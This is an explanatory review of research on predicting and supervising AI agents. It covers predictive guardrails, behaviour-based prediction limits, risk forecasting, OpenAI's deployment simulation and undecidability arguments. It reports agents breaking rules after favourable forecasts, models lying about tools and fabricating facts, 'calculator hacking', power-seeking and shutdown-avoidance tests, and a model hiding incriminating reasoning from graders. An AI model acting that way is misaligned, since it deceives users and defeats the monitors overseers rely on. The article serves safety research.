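Developers of predictive guardrails usually report how safe the whole system is, which doesn't show whether the predictions make it safer. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, a diagnostic study, examines the steps between the predictions and the system's safety. It compares an agent without a predictor, an agent that can choose to consult one, and an agent whose actions must pass a predictor's check. The check can block an action and send it back for revision, as in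 SafePred.

The study tested four agent models on digital office work and simulated household tasks, normally using the same model as agent and predictor. In the table, "safety" is a score from 0 to 100 for following the rules on data and tools, and "completion" is a similar score for finishing the work. "Safe success" is the percentage of household runs that completed the task and demonstrably passed the safety checks.

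| Agent model | Digital safety: none / optional / enforced | Digital completion: none / enforced | Household safe success: none / enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 26.0 |

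The enforced check improved safety on digital work by 3 to 10 points for all four models, but two of them completed noticeably less work as a result. In the household setting, it helped only Gemini and made GLM considerably worse. The title's "not always" is fair, but the results for digital work are better than it suggests.

The enforced check also used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction on digital work and 3.15 times as many on household tasks, because the predictor has to reread the history and the rules for every proposal.

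Letting agents choose whether to consult the predictor had little effect, and it lowered safety on digital tasks for two of the models. Agents consulted the predictor in 25 to 47 percent of digital tasks and in at most 16 percent of household tasks. On digital tasks, they changed their next action after about 90 percent of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe never exceeded 20 percent.

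Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found a similar problem in tasks unrelated to safety. In games and robot tasks, they let agents try out actions in an exact copy of the environment, so the forecasts were correct. Most models still did worse on average than without the copy. A good world model is of little use to an agent that doesn't know when to consult it or how to use its predictions. Across all the tests, which also included questions about images, some agents used the world model in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and agents misused about 15 percent of the predictions.

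### How high accuracy can hide missed risks

The diagnostic study also tested predictors separately from the agents, on recorded runs. Seven models predicted whether the agent's next action would be risky, and did the same for later actions, up to five beyond it. The later predictions were partly a test of policy modelling, because the models had to anticipate which actions the agent would choose as well as what would follow.

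The study distinguishes *accuracy*, the share of all judgements that are correct, from *recall*, the share of risky actions that the predictor flags. Recall is therefore one minus the miss rate. If TP is the number of risky actions flagged, FN the number missed, TN the number of safe actions passed and FP the number of false alarms, then

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN),

recall = TP / (TP + FN).

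When risky actions are rare, accuracy mostly measures how well a predictor recognises safe ones. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are risky, and a predictor flags 8 of them and raises 10 false alarms. It classifies 978 actions correctly, so its accuracy is 97.8 percent, but its recall, the share of risky actions it catches, is only 40 percent. A program that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy, 98.0 percent, and a recall of zero.

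Beyond the first action, several predictors in the study had sharply lower recall but fairly steady accuracy, though some of the household results recovered at the third action. A supervisor who chose a predictor by its accuracy could therefore easily pick one that misses more dangers, especially those several steps away, which predictive guardrails are meant to catch.

Published results often omit recall, the share of risky actions that a guardrail catches. Chen and colleagues had SafePred label individual actions in recorded WASP runs and reported 90.6 percent accuracy and a 4.5 percent false-alarm rate. These figures imply that SafePred missed about half of the risky actions if a tenth of all the actions were risky, and about a fifth if three tenths were.

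### Does the content of the forecast matter?

If a guardrail's forecasts make an agent safer, corrupting those forecasts should make the agent less safe. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tested this on digital work by altering the predictor's output. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, replacing the predictor's explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered completion from 82.4 to 71.9.

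The study concludes that agents don't faithfully use the content of predictions. But four of its five alterations, including this one, kept the predictor's verdict on whether the action was risky and changed only what accompanied it, so the check still relied on a real forecast. The result shows that blocking an action can protect people even when the agent doesn't know why it was blocked. The explanation mainly helped the agent find another way to finish its work.

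The fifth alteration reversed the predictor's judgement, so the check tended to block actions the predictor rated safe and allow those it rated risky. Completion fell to 13.7, which left the agent few opportunities to break a rule, and the safety score rose to 90.1. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, completion fell to 4.7 and safety reached 100.

Removing, garbling or replacing the explanation made GLM-5.3-Flash safer too, but it made Gemini less safe and less productive, so Gemini apparently did use the content of the explanations.

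The study also ran the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and had the guardrail judge the actual result instead of a forecast. This removes errors in predicting the action's immediate effect. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, but the scores of the other two models tested this way fell slightly.

A trial run of one action covers only one step. It is like checking that a car has not yet hit a wall, whereas a safety filter would check that the car can still stop. An agent can pass every such trial and still reach a position where the only actions that finish the task are unsafe.

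Agents can also treat a favourable forecast as permission. In one run, the agent consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report because filing is irreversible. The predictor returned a risk of zero and the agent filed the report, but the benchmark's evaluator recorded that the agent had broken the rules on which cases it could access.

In one simulated household run, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The check blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor gave a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured the water with the power still on. The predictor's reasoning mentioned the live strip both times.

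## How far can an AI system's behaviour be forecast from what it has done?

A predictive guardrail predicts the next few steps of a run that has already started. Other decisions require a forecast of what the AI system will do in situations it hasn't met yet. For example, a company needs such a forecast before it gives the agent on its servers new permissions or replaces it with a newer version. The obvious evidence is what the system has done so far.

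### What a perfect record leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what an observer can prove about an agent's decisions by watching it. Their observer has watched the agent in one environment long enough to know exactly how often each decision led to each outcome. The observer must then predict what the agent will do after something in the environment changes.

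One analysis assumes that the agent has its own world model and picks the decision with the highest expected utility, where utility, Y, is a number between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its world model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the old environment. The observer can't look inside the agent, so any world model that fits those probabilities might be the agent's. Two such models can match on everything in the old environment but differ on the new one.

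The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better under every model that fits the record. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety. If the company could prove that its agent won't delete the last backup, the company could accept some doubt about what the agent will do instead.

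Suppose the change fixes some variable Z at the value z in every case. Let P_a(z) be the share of past cases with Z = z when the agent took decision a, and let E_a(z) be the average utility in those cases. If the agent knows nothing else about a case when it decides, the observer can rule out decision b exactly when some other decision a satisfies

E_a(z) P_a(z) > E_b(z) P_b(z) + 1 − P_b(z).

The left side is the lowest utility the agent could expect from a. Where Z already had the value z, fixing it changes nothing, so the outcome is in the record. In all other cases, nobody has observed what a leads to when Z = z, and the observer must allow for an agent that expects a utility of 0. The right side is the highest utility the agent could expect from b, assuming a utility of 1 in every unobserved case. The full theorem also covers agents that first see other facts about the case, again by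 comparing a lowest value with a highest one.

### Two models of the same patients

In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The result also depends on the patient's blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1. Of every 100 patients, 40 have Z = 1. Treatment 1 works for all 40, and treatment 0 works for 20. Among the other 60 patients, each treatment works for 20. Overall, treatment 1 helps 60 patients and treatment 0 helps 40, so the AI prefers treatment 1.

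Now the hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which sets everybody's blood pressure to Z = 1. Treatment 1 has never failed a patient with Z = 1, so it looks like the safe prediction. But the AI might have either of two world models, which give these numbers of successes per 100 patients on the drug:

| Patients | Model A: treatment 0 | Model A: treatment 1 | Model B: treatment 0 | Model B: treatment 1 |
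|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who had Z = 1 anyway | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 whose Z the drug changes | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| All 100 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

An AI with model A would choose treatment 1, and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0. Both models fit the record perfectly, because it contains no patient whose blood pressure the drug has changed. Patients who have Z = 1 without the drug may differ from the others in fitness or habits, so their results may not apply to patients who take it.

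The inequality also shows that the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Ruling out treatment 0 would require 0.4 to be greater than 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and ruling out treatment 1 would require 0.2 to be greater than 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The record does narrow the range of the AI's possible expected advantage from treatment 1 over treatment 0. Without any record, it could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but with the record it must lie between −0.4 and 0.8.

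The observer could rule out treatment 0 if the record covered enough of the new situation. If a share s of patients had Z = 1 without the drug, and the treatments worked as well for them as before, s would have to be greater than 0.5s + 1 − s. This means more than two thirds of the old cases would already have to look like the new ones.

### What the theorem assumes

Real agents don't have perfectly accurate beliefs or always pick the best option. If the AI's probabilities for the old environment may be off by up to 0.1 in total, the advantage of treatment 1 could be as low as −0.55 instead of −0.4. If the agent only notices differences larger than some amount λ, the left side of the inequality has to exceed the right by more than λ.

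The AI may also pursue something slightly different from the utility that people measure. If its notion of recovery agrees with the doctors' for at least 90 percent of the patients they count as recovered, the lower limit is −0.64. If nobody knows how the two notions are related, the lower limit is −1, and the record proves nothing about the AI's choice.

All these relaxations make prediction harder. Additional knowledge, such as a record from several environments or a partial account of what causes what, makes it easier. The observer also has to know what the change is. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something about Z has changed but nobody knows how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. The record must also include every decision the agent could make. If an agent has always asked before deleting a file, its record contains no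 evidence about what happens when it doesn't ask.

The theorem limits what a supervisor can prove, but a supervisor can often make a good guess without proof. Model B is strange because a treatment that worked for all of the first 40 patients fails for all of the other 60. Most people would bet on treatment 1, and they would probably be right. But that bet depends on an opinion about which world models an AI is likely to have. The AI's behaviour can't confirm that opinion, so there is good reason to look for evidence beyond its decisions.

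### Learning to read one model's reasoning

Many language models write out long reasoning before they answer. This *reasoning trace* may not fully explain the answer, because models often leave out things that affected it, such as a hint in the prompt. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) instead use the trace to train a second model, which predicts from a single trace what the first model, the *target*, would do if run again.

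Levy and colleagues' forecaster predicts how likely the target is to give the same answer on another run, and which parts of the prompt mattered. A part matters more if the target gives its answer much less often when that part is missing. They produced the training labels without human annotators, by running the target ten times on each prompt and ten more times on each version with a part removed. If an answer appears in nine of ten runs with a certain sentence in the prompt and three of ten without it, the sentence mattered a great deal.

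The forecaster starts as a copy of the target's weights, with a new output layer that produces scores instead of words. Training then adjusts the whole copy. For the question about the prompt, the forecaster's input is the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, followed by the prompt again. This kind of language model processes each word using only the text before it, so it can score a sentence in the prompt in light of the answer only if that sentence appears again after the answer.

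The targets were two small models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B, working on problems in logic and fact-checking and, for OLMo, mathematics. Levy and colleagues compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger commercial models that read the same traces without special training. The scores are rank correlations. A score of 1 means that the forecasts put all the cases in the right order, and 0 means that the order is no better than chance. These are the scores for Qwen:

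| Question | Trained forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the answer recur? | 0.740 | 0.267 | 0.224 |
| Which parts of the prompt mattered? | 0.653 | 0.522 | 0.417 |

The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation estimated for the larger models. The gap in performance is widest on the first question, where the large models did only a little better than chance. On another test, which asked whether a hint had changed OLMo's answer, Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the forecaster, scoring 0.768 against 0.800.

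Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, support this for only one of the two questions. Without the reasoning, the OLMo forecaster's score on whether the answer would recur fell from 0.568 to 0.316. Its score on which parts of the prompt mattered fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the prompt and the answer contained nearly all the useful information for that question.

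A forecaster of this kind is built for one target model. All its training labels come from running that target, and its performance also depends on the weights copied from the target. When Levy and colleagues started from random weights instead, the OLMo scores fell to 0.477 and 0.534. Training only the new output layer, with the copied weights frozen, gave 0.475 and 0.245. After an update to the target, a supervisor would need at least new labels to be sure of the forecasts. A company that rents a commercial model cannot copy its weights.

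The forecasts also transfer poorly to new kinds of problem. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two of the three sets of problems and tested them on the third. The scores for predicting whether the answer would recur were 0.242 on fact-checking, 0.118 on mathematics and 0.005 on logic. Up to 600 further training steps on the new problems raised these scores to 0.539, 0.193 and 0.438 respectively. Forecasts for the question about the prompt transferred better, scoring between 0.368 and 0.650 before the extra training and between 0.641 and 0.846 after it.

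Such a forecaster is most useful to a supervisor for choosing which answers to check first. It can rank answers well without giving accurate probabilities. In the earlier example of pausing the agent on the servers, the company had to know whether the risk was above or below one in 2,000, which labels from ten runs can't show.

### From a few hundred requests to many thousands

A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 replies will probably not appear in a small test, but it will appear every day in a service with millions of users. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable reply, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful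 reply to 74 percent of the requests.

Ten thousand replies per request is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore use *importance sampling*, a standard method for estimating rare events. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, collect k replies from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. The estimate is

(1/k) Σ h(x) p(x) / q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that reply, and q(x) is the altered model's. If the altered model gives a certain harmful reply once in 100 attempts and the original once in 100,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many replies. It works best when the alteration makes the right replies more common,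 and a kind of harm that it leaves rare could still escape notice.

This gives the risk of one known request, but a developer also needs to know about requests that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the same quantity, the probability p that a given request produces the behaviour, and examine how the highest values of p grow as the number of requests increases.

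Let Q(n) be the level of p that only one request in n reaches. Jones and colleagues find that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor whenever n grows tenfold. In an invented test of 1,000 requests, for example, the top one in 100 has p of at least 0.0006 percent and the top one in 1,000 has at least 0.012 percent. The natural logarithms are about −12 and −9, so the factor is 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n give −6.75 and then about −5.06. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 requests is therefore a probability of about 0.6 percent, 50 times the highest value in the test.

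In practice, the forecast comes from a straight line fitted to the ten highest values, with each value p converted to −log(−log p) and plotted against log n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions. With only ten points, a different sample of requests can change the slope and therefore the forecast.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with up to 100,000 generated requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72 percent of cases and too low in 34 percent. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low in 72 percent of cases.

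The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. Since 72 percent of the forecasts were within one power of ten, the other 28 percent must have missed by an average of at least about 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of roughly 3,000. Even these misses were tiny in absolute terms because the probabilities were so small, but they would make a noticeable difference in a service handling a billion requests.

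For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute but isn't quite what a developer cares about. They also ran a smaller test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote whole replies. In that test, forecasts of whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts were right 75 percent of the time.

They also studied misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, by giving a model multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. When no instructions in the test sample had made the misaligned option the more likely one, the forecast for the worst instructions was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The extrapolation therefore helped only a little.

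All these forecasts assume that later requests come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens otherwise, and they point out that attackers adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. For the agent on the servers, 1,000 ordinary nights might support a forecast for the worst of 100,000 ordinary nights, but not for nights when the disk is full.

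### Forecasting a model before its release

Before releasing a new model, a laboratory can run it and see what it does, but it is hard to reproduce the situations that users will create. Tests that people write for this purpose tend to be harder and stranger than ordinary use, and models often recognise them as tests.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes *deployment simulation*, OpenAI's method for forecasting a new model's behaviour. The researchers take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and searches for new ones. The rates of misbehaviour in the simulation are the forecast, which the researchers compare with the rates in real traffic after release.

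Simulated conversations seem realistic to models. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it answered yes for 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional tests.

Their most careful comparison concerns GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

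| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Content on violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two rows are impressive because the simulation correctly predicted a threefold rise in one behaviour and a fall of more than a third in the other. The worst miss is in the last row, "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled, reaching 21 times the predicted level.

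OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across three releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it did no better on the average score they had chosen in advance.

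The simulation did better on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer than a forecast of no change in eight of 11 cases. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and choosing those cases afterwards puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage. It is fairer to compare the simulation with OpenAI's conventional tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 large changes, and the conventional tests did so in seven.

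The GPT-5.4 forecasts show how easily such a comparison can go wrong. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones six weeks later, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts seemed slightly better than assuming no change, but this advantage disappeared when the team found that somebody had copied the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The team deserves much credit for publishing the forecasts and the corrections, which let outsiders see that the evidence is mixed.

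To find the source of the errors, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had already had with GPT-5.4. Any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation itself, for instance from tools that worked differently. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, but the models were successive versions of one product, and a model with new abilities might attract quite different requests. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models.

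People outside the laboratory can use a less accurate version of this method, based on public data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

No version of the simulation can forecast very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about one message in 200,000, so a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would almost certainly not appear. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the simulation with methods like importance sampling. This would help only if the old conversations contain situations that can trigger the failure.

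### Forecasting what agents will do

Simulating an agent is harder than simulating a conversation, because the agent's commands change files and services, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the very harm being forecast. Long runs also produce failures that don't appear in short tests. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after a series of incidents and built new tests from them. It now recommends tests whose runs match real use in kind and length.

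To simulate runs of its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI uses a language model to generate the tools' responses. This simulator can draw on the original run, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool responses. Williams and colleagues tested whether another model could tell the real ending of a run from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6 percent of pairs when the simulator had none of these resources, and in 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all of them. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own earlier tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

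OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a forecast made this way. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the new model received about 53 percent fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the forecast on release day, before it could compare the prediction with the model's behaviour after release. The company also warns that its employees' tasks may differ from those of outside users.

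The graders judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and according to the same document, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the graders saw less of the misbehaviour. Tests of the model's actions also show an improvement, which suggests that the fall is at least partly real. In simulated office work under the default instructions, the share of runs with a harmful outcome fell from 8.0 to 3.0 percent.

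## Can a supervisor predict a learner that is more capable, or that reacts to the prediction?

A forecast based on past behaviour works best when the new learner resembles the old one and doesn't react to the forecast. But a learner may be far more capable than its supervisor, or it may change its behaviour because the supervisor has predicted and blocked it. There are well-known arguments that prediction is impossible in both cases, but they usually prove something weaker than people conclude from them.

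### Chess moves and chess results

Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well by making the same moves, so weaker players can't predict them all. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, who described the difficulty writers have with inventing minds greater than their own.

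*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the same idea as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

This proof covers only a person who predicts every decision without help. A beginner with a second copy of Deep Blue could enter the position and read off the next move. A company with a copy of its agent can likewise run the copy first, as OpenAI does when it simulates a deployment. The supervisor then doesn't have to be as capable as the agent, although the copy may behave differently if its input differs or it makes random choices. Yampolskiy also accepts that people can make statistical predictions that are better than chance.

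A common reply is that we can often predict the result without predicting the moves. According to Arbital, as a chess program improves, we become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a beginner gives each a 5 percent chance. The beginner might make the same forecast for a program that moves at random, so the forecast doesn't show that the beginner should expect to lose to Deep Blue but has a decent chance against the random program.

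To oversee an agent, the company needs to predict whether it will do one of a few harmful things on the way to its goal. An agent ordered to free some disk space will very probably free it, but the company also needs to know whether the last backup will survive. Yampolskiy argues that most paths to any desirable state are unsafe or have bad side effects. Unlike a chess player, who doesn't mind which pieces are left after a win, the company cares a great deal about what is left on its disks. It doesn't need to predict the agent's exact steps, such as the order in which it compresses old logs.

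Deep Blue's programmers could be confident that it would try to win because they had written the rule it used to compare positions. Nobody wrote such a rule for a language model, and Bellot and colleagues showed that a record of an agent's past choices may not determine its next one. The reply from chess is therefore weaker for today's agents than for Deep Blue.

If the supervisor can veto each action, it doesn't have to foresee the agent's choices. A weak player can check that none of Deep Blue's legal replies captures the queen, and Deep Blue's skill gives it no extra legal moves. Capability becomes a problem when the supervisor's knowledge of the possible moves and their effects is incomplete. The agent may then use facts that people don't know, in ways that nobody would recognise in advance. Yampolskiy cites chemistry as a well-understood domain, where even a very smart agent could not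 turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents, and human psychology as a poorly understood one. A backup on a disconnected disk is closer to the chemistry case, and a human reviewer who reads the agent's explanations is closer to the psychology case.

Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability doesn't support his conclusion that AI can never be completely safe. A safety filter kept a model car on its track without advance information about what the driver would do. Complete safety may still be impossible, but the better reason for thinking so is that the supervisor's world model is never perfect.

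### No program can judge every program

A different argument comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't work out. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no checker can correctly report, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm people.

The proof starts from the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer it correctly in every case. For any program T, we can write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes. A perfect harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

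Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that is easy to read but very hard to judge. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass a test run of any practical length.

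Harm is easier to confirm than safety. Once a program has performed a forbidden operation, anyone watching it can confirm the violation. But a program that has behaved well for a year may still perform one at the next step, and Pérez-Acle proves that no sound checking method can confirm the safety of every safe program. A rule such as "answer every request eventually" is even harder to check. No method can confirm every violation, because a late answer may still arrive, or every case of compliance, because the program may fail to answer a later request.

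The theorem doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program, but so can an ordinary laptop, apart from its limited memory. They acknowledge that people use billions of programs without a proof of safety, with enough confidence for practical purposes. Their doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence is reasonable, but it isn't part of the theorem. They base it on the fact that it is harder to assume anything about how programs that learn will eventually behave.

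The hard cases are rare among random programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6 percent were unsafe. For the longest programs, a test run of 8 steps missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones. A run of 64 steps missed only two unsafe programs across all lengths, and a run of 128 steps missed none. These results give a supervisor little assurance about a learner that writes programs for a purpose.

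Real computers run for a limited time, so the question can be answered, but not necessarily quickly. To learn whether a program does harm within an hour, a supervisor can run it in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in every case. The proof imagines a program that contains a copy of the checker, runs that copy on the program itself, and then does the opposite of what it predicts. If the copy gives its verdict before the hour is up, the verdict is wrong. Limited memory doesn't help much either. A program with only 300 bits of memory can be in 2³⁰⁰ different states, far more than any computer could go through.

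### Refusing whatever nobody can prove safe

A supervisor doesn't have to judge every program. It can approve those it can prove safe and refuse the rest, including some that are harmless. Let O be the set of programs the supervisor must admit for the work to get done, P the set of all safe programs, and A the set it actually admits. Pérez-Acle states the requirement as

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The supervisor admits everything it has to and nothing unsafe. If the company's agent only needs scripts that compress logs and restart services, A could be the set of scripts with no command that can delete anything. A program can quickly check a script for such commands without having to solve the halting problem.

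*On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) adds that people can still build a particular AI system that is provably aligned, even though no general test exists. It recommends systems that always halt. Such a system may still be unsafe, but people can settle questions about it by computation, including whether it is safe.

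Alfonseca and colleagues reject restrictions of this kind for a superintelligence. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs a general programming language and takes the state of the world as its input. This is a strong objection to proving things about the learner itself. It is weaker if the supervisor checks only what the learner submits, because even a very capable learner can write a simple program, and the supervisor can require one.

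The supervisor also turns away some safe work. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of rules fails to approve some safe program of about the same length as the rules, so longer rules never eliminate the problem. In practice, the share of safe systems rejected depends on how crude the rules are. In tests on tiny systems, the simplest rule, which accepts only systems with no forbidden operation anywhere, accepted 71.9 percent of the safe systems with three possible states and 47.3 percent of those with five. More careful methods could certify 98.2 percent of all programs of up to four instructions for safety, without error.

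Linux, the operating system on most servers, already has a supervisor like this. Linux lets developers run small programs, called eBPF programs, in its kernel, the core of the system. A verifier tries to prove that each program is safe before it runs, and rejects it if the proof fails. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) describes safe programs that the verifier rejects. One of them checks that a number is at most 499 and then uses it as an index into a table of 501 bytes. The verifier does not keep the link between two copies of the number, so it calculates that the number could be as high as 511 and rejects the program.

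After a rejection, developers have to find another way to write the same thing. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is difficult because the error message shows where the verifier stopped, not where the program lost the proof it needed. An AI agent would face the same problem if its supervisor refused an action without a useful explanation.

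Sun proposes to reduce the refusals without trusting anything new. When the verifier cannot establish a fact it needs, a large program outside the kernel looks for a proof. A much smaller program inside the kernel, of about 5,000 lines, checks each step and accepts only a valid proof. With this addition, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs (79 percent) passed. The 512 included the same programs compiled with different settings, so many had failed for similar reasons, and the share could be quite different for other software.

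*Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes applying this division of labour to very powerful AI. The AI would find the proof of its own safety, and people would only have to understand the specification and a simple checker, which could be a few hundred lines long. The learner's capability would help the supervisor, since finding a proof is much harder than checking one. But the kernel's proofs concern narrow facts about small programs. For an AI agent, somebody would first have to write down what counts as harm, and if they got that wrong, a correct proof would not show that the agent is safe.

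The impossibility theorem applies only to verdicts given before the program runs. A supervisor that checks each command during the run can still block one that would delete the last backup, even if it couldn't predict whether the program would reach that command.

### Doing the opposite of the prediction

Even a simple learner can be impossible to predict if it responds to the prediction. A lamp could be wired to turn on when someone enters the prediction "off", and to turn off when someone enters "on", so that no prediction entered would come true. Ismael calls this a counterpredictive device in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, and finds it easy to establish that one could exist, even in a world where the past completely determines the future.

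A person can predict the lamp by keeping the prediction private. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in the 1960s that secrecy isn't always enough. *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, by Lewis and Richardson, sets out his argument with two characters, a predictor and an avoider who wants above all to be unpredictable. If the avoider has the same information as the predictor and can calculate equally well, it can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do something else. Reversing the prediction at the last moment doesn't help the predictor, because the avoider would work out the reversal too.

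Lewis and Richardson found a hidden premise in this argument, that both characters have enough time and computing power to finish their calculations. Suppose the avoider can carry out 1,000 steps. The predictor has to work through what the avoider does with them, which might take 1,100 steps. The avoider can't repeat that calculation in 1,000 steps, so the prediction succeeds. An avoider with 2,000 steps may be able to repeat it, but a predictor with 2,200 could again predict the avoider. There may be a predictor that can beat any given avoider, and an avoider that can beat any given predictor, but the two needn't both be able to finish when they face each other.

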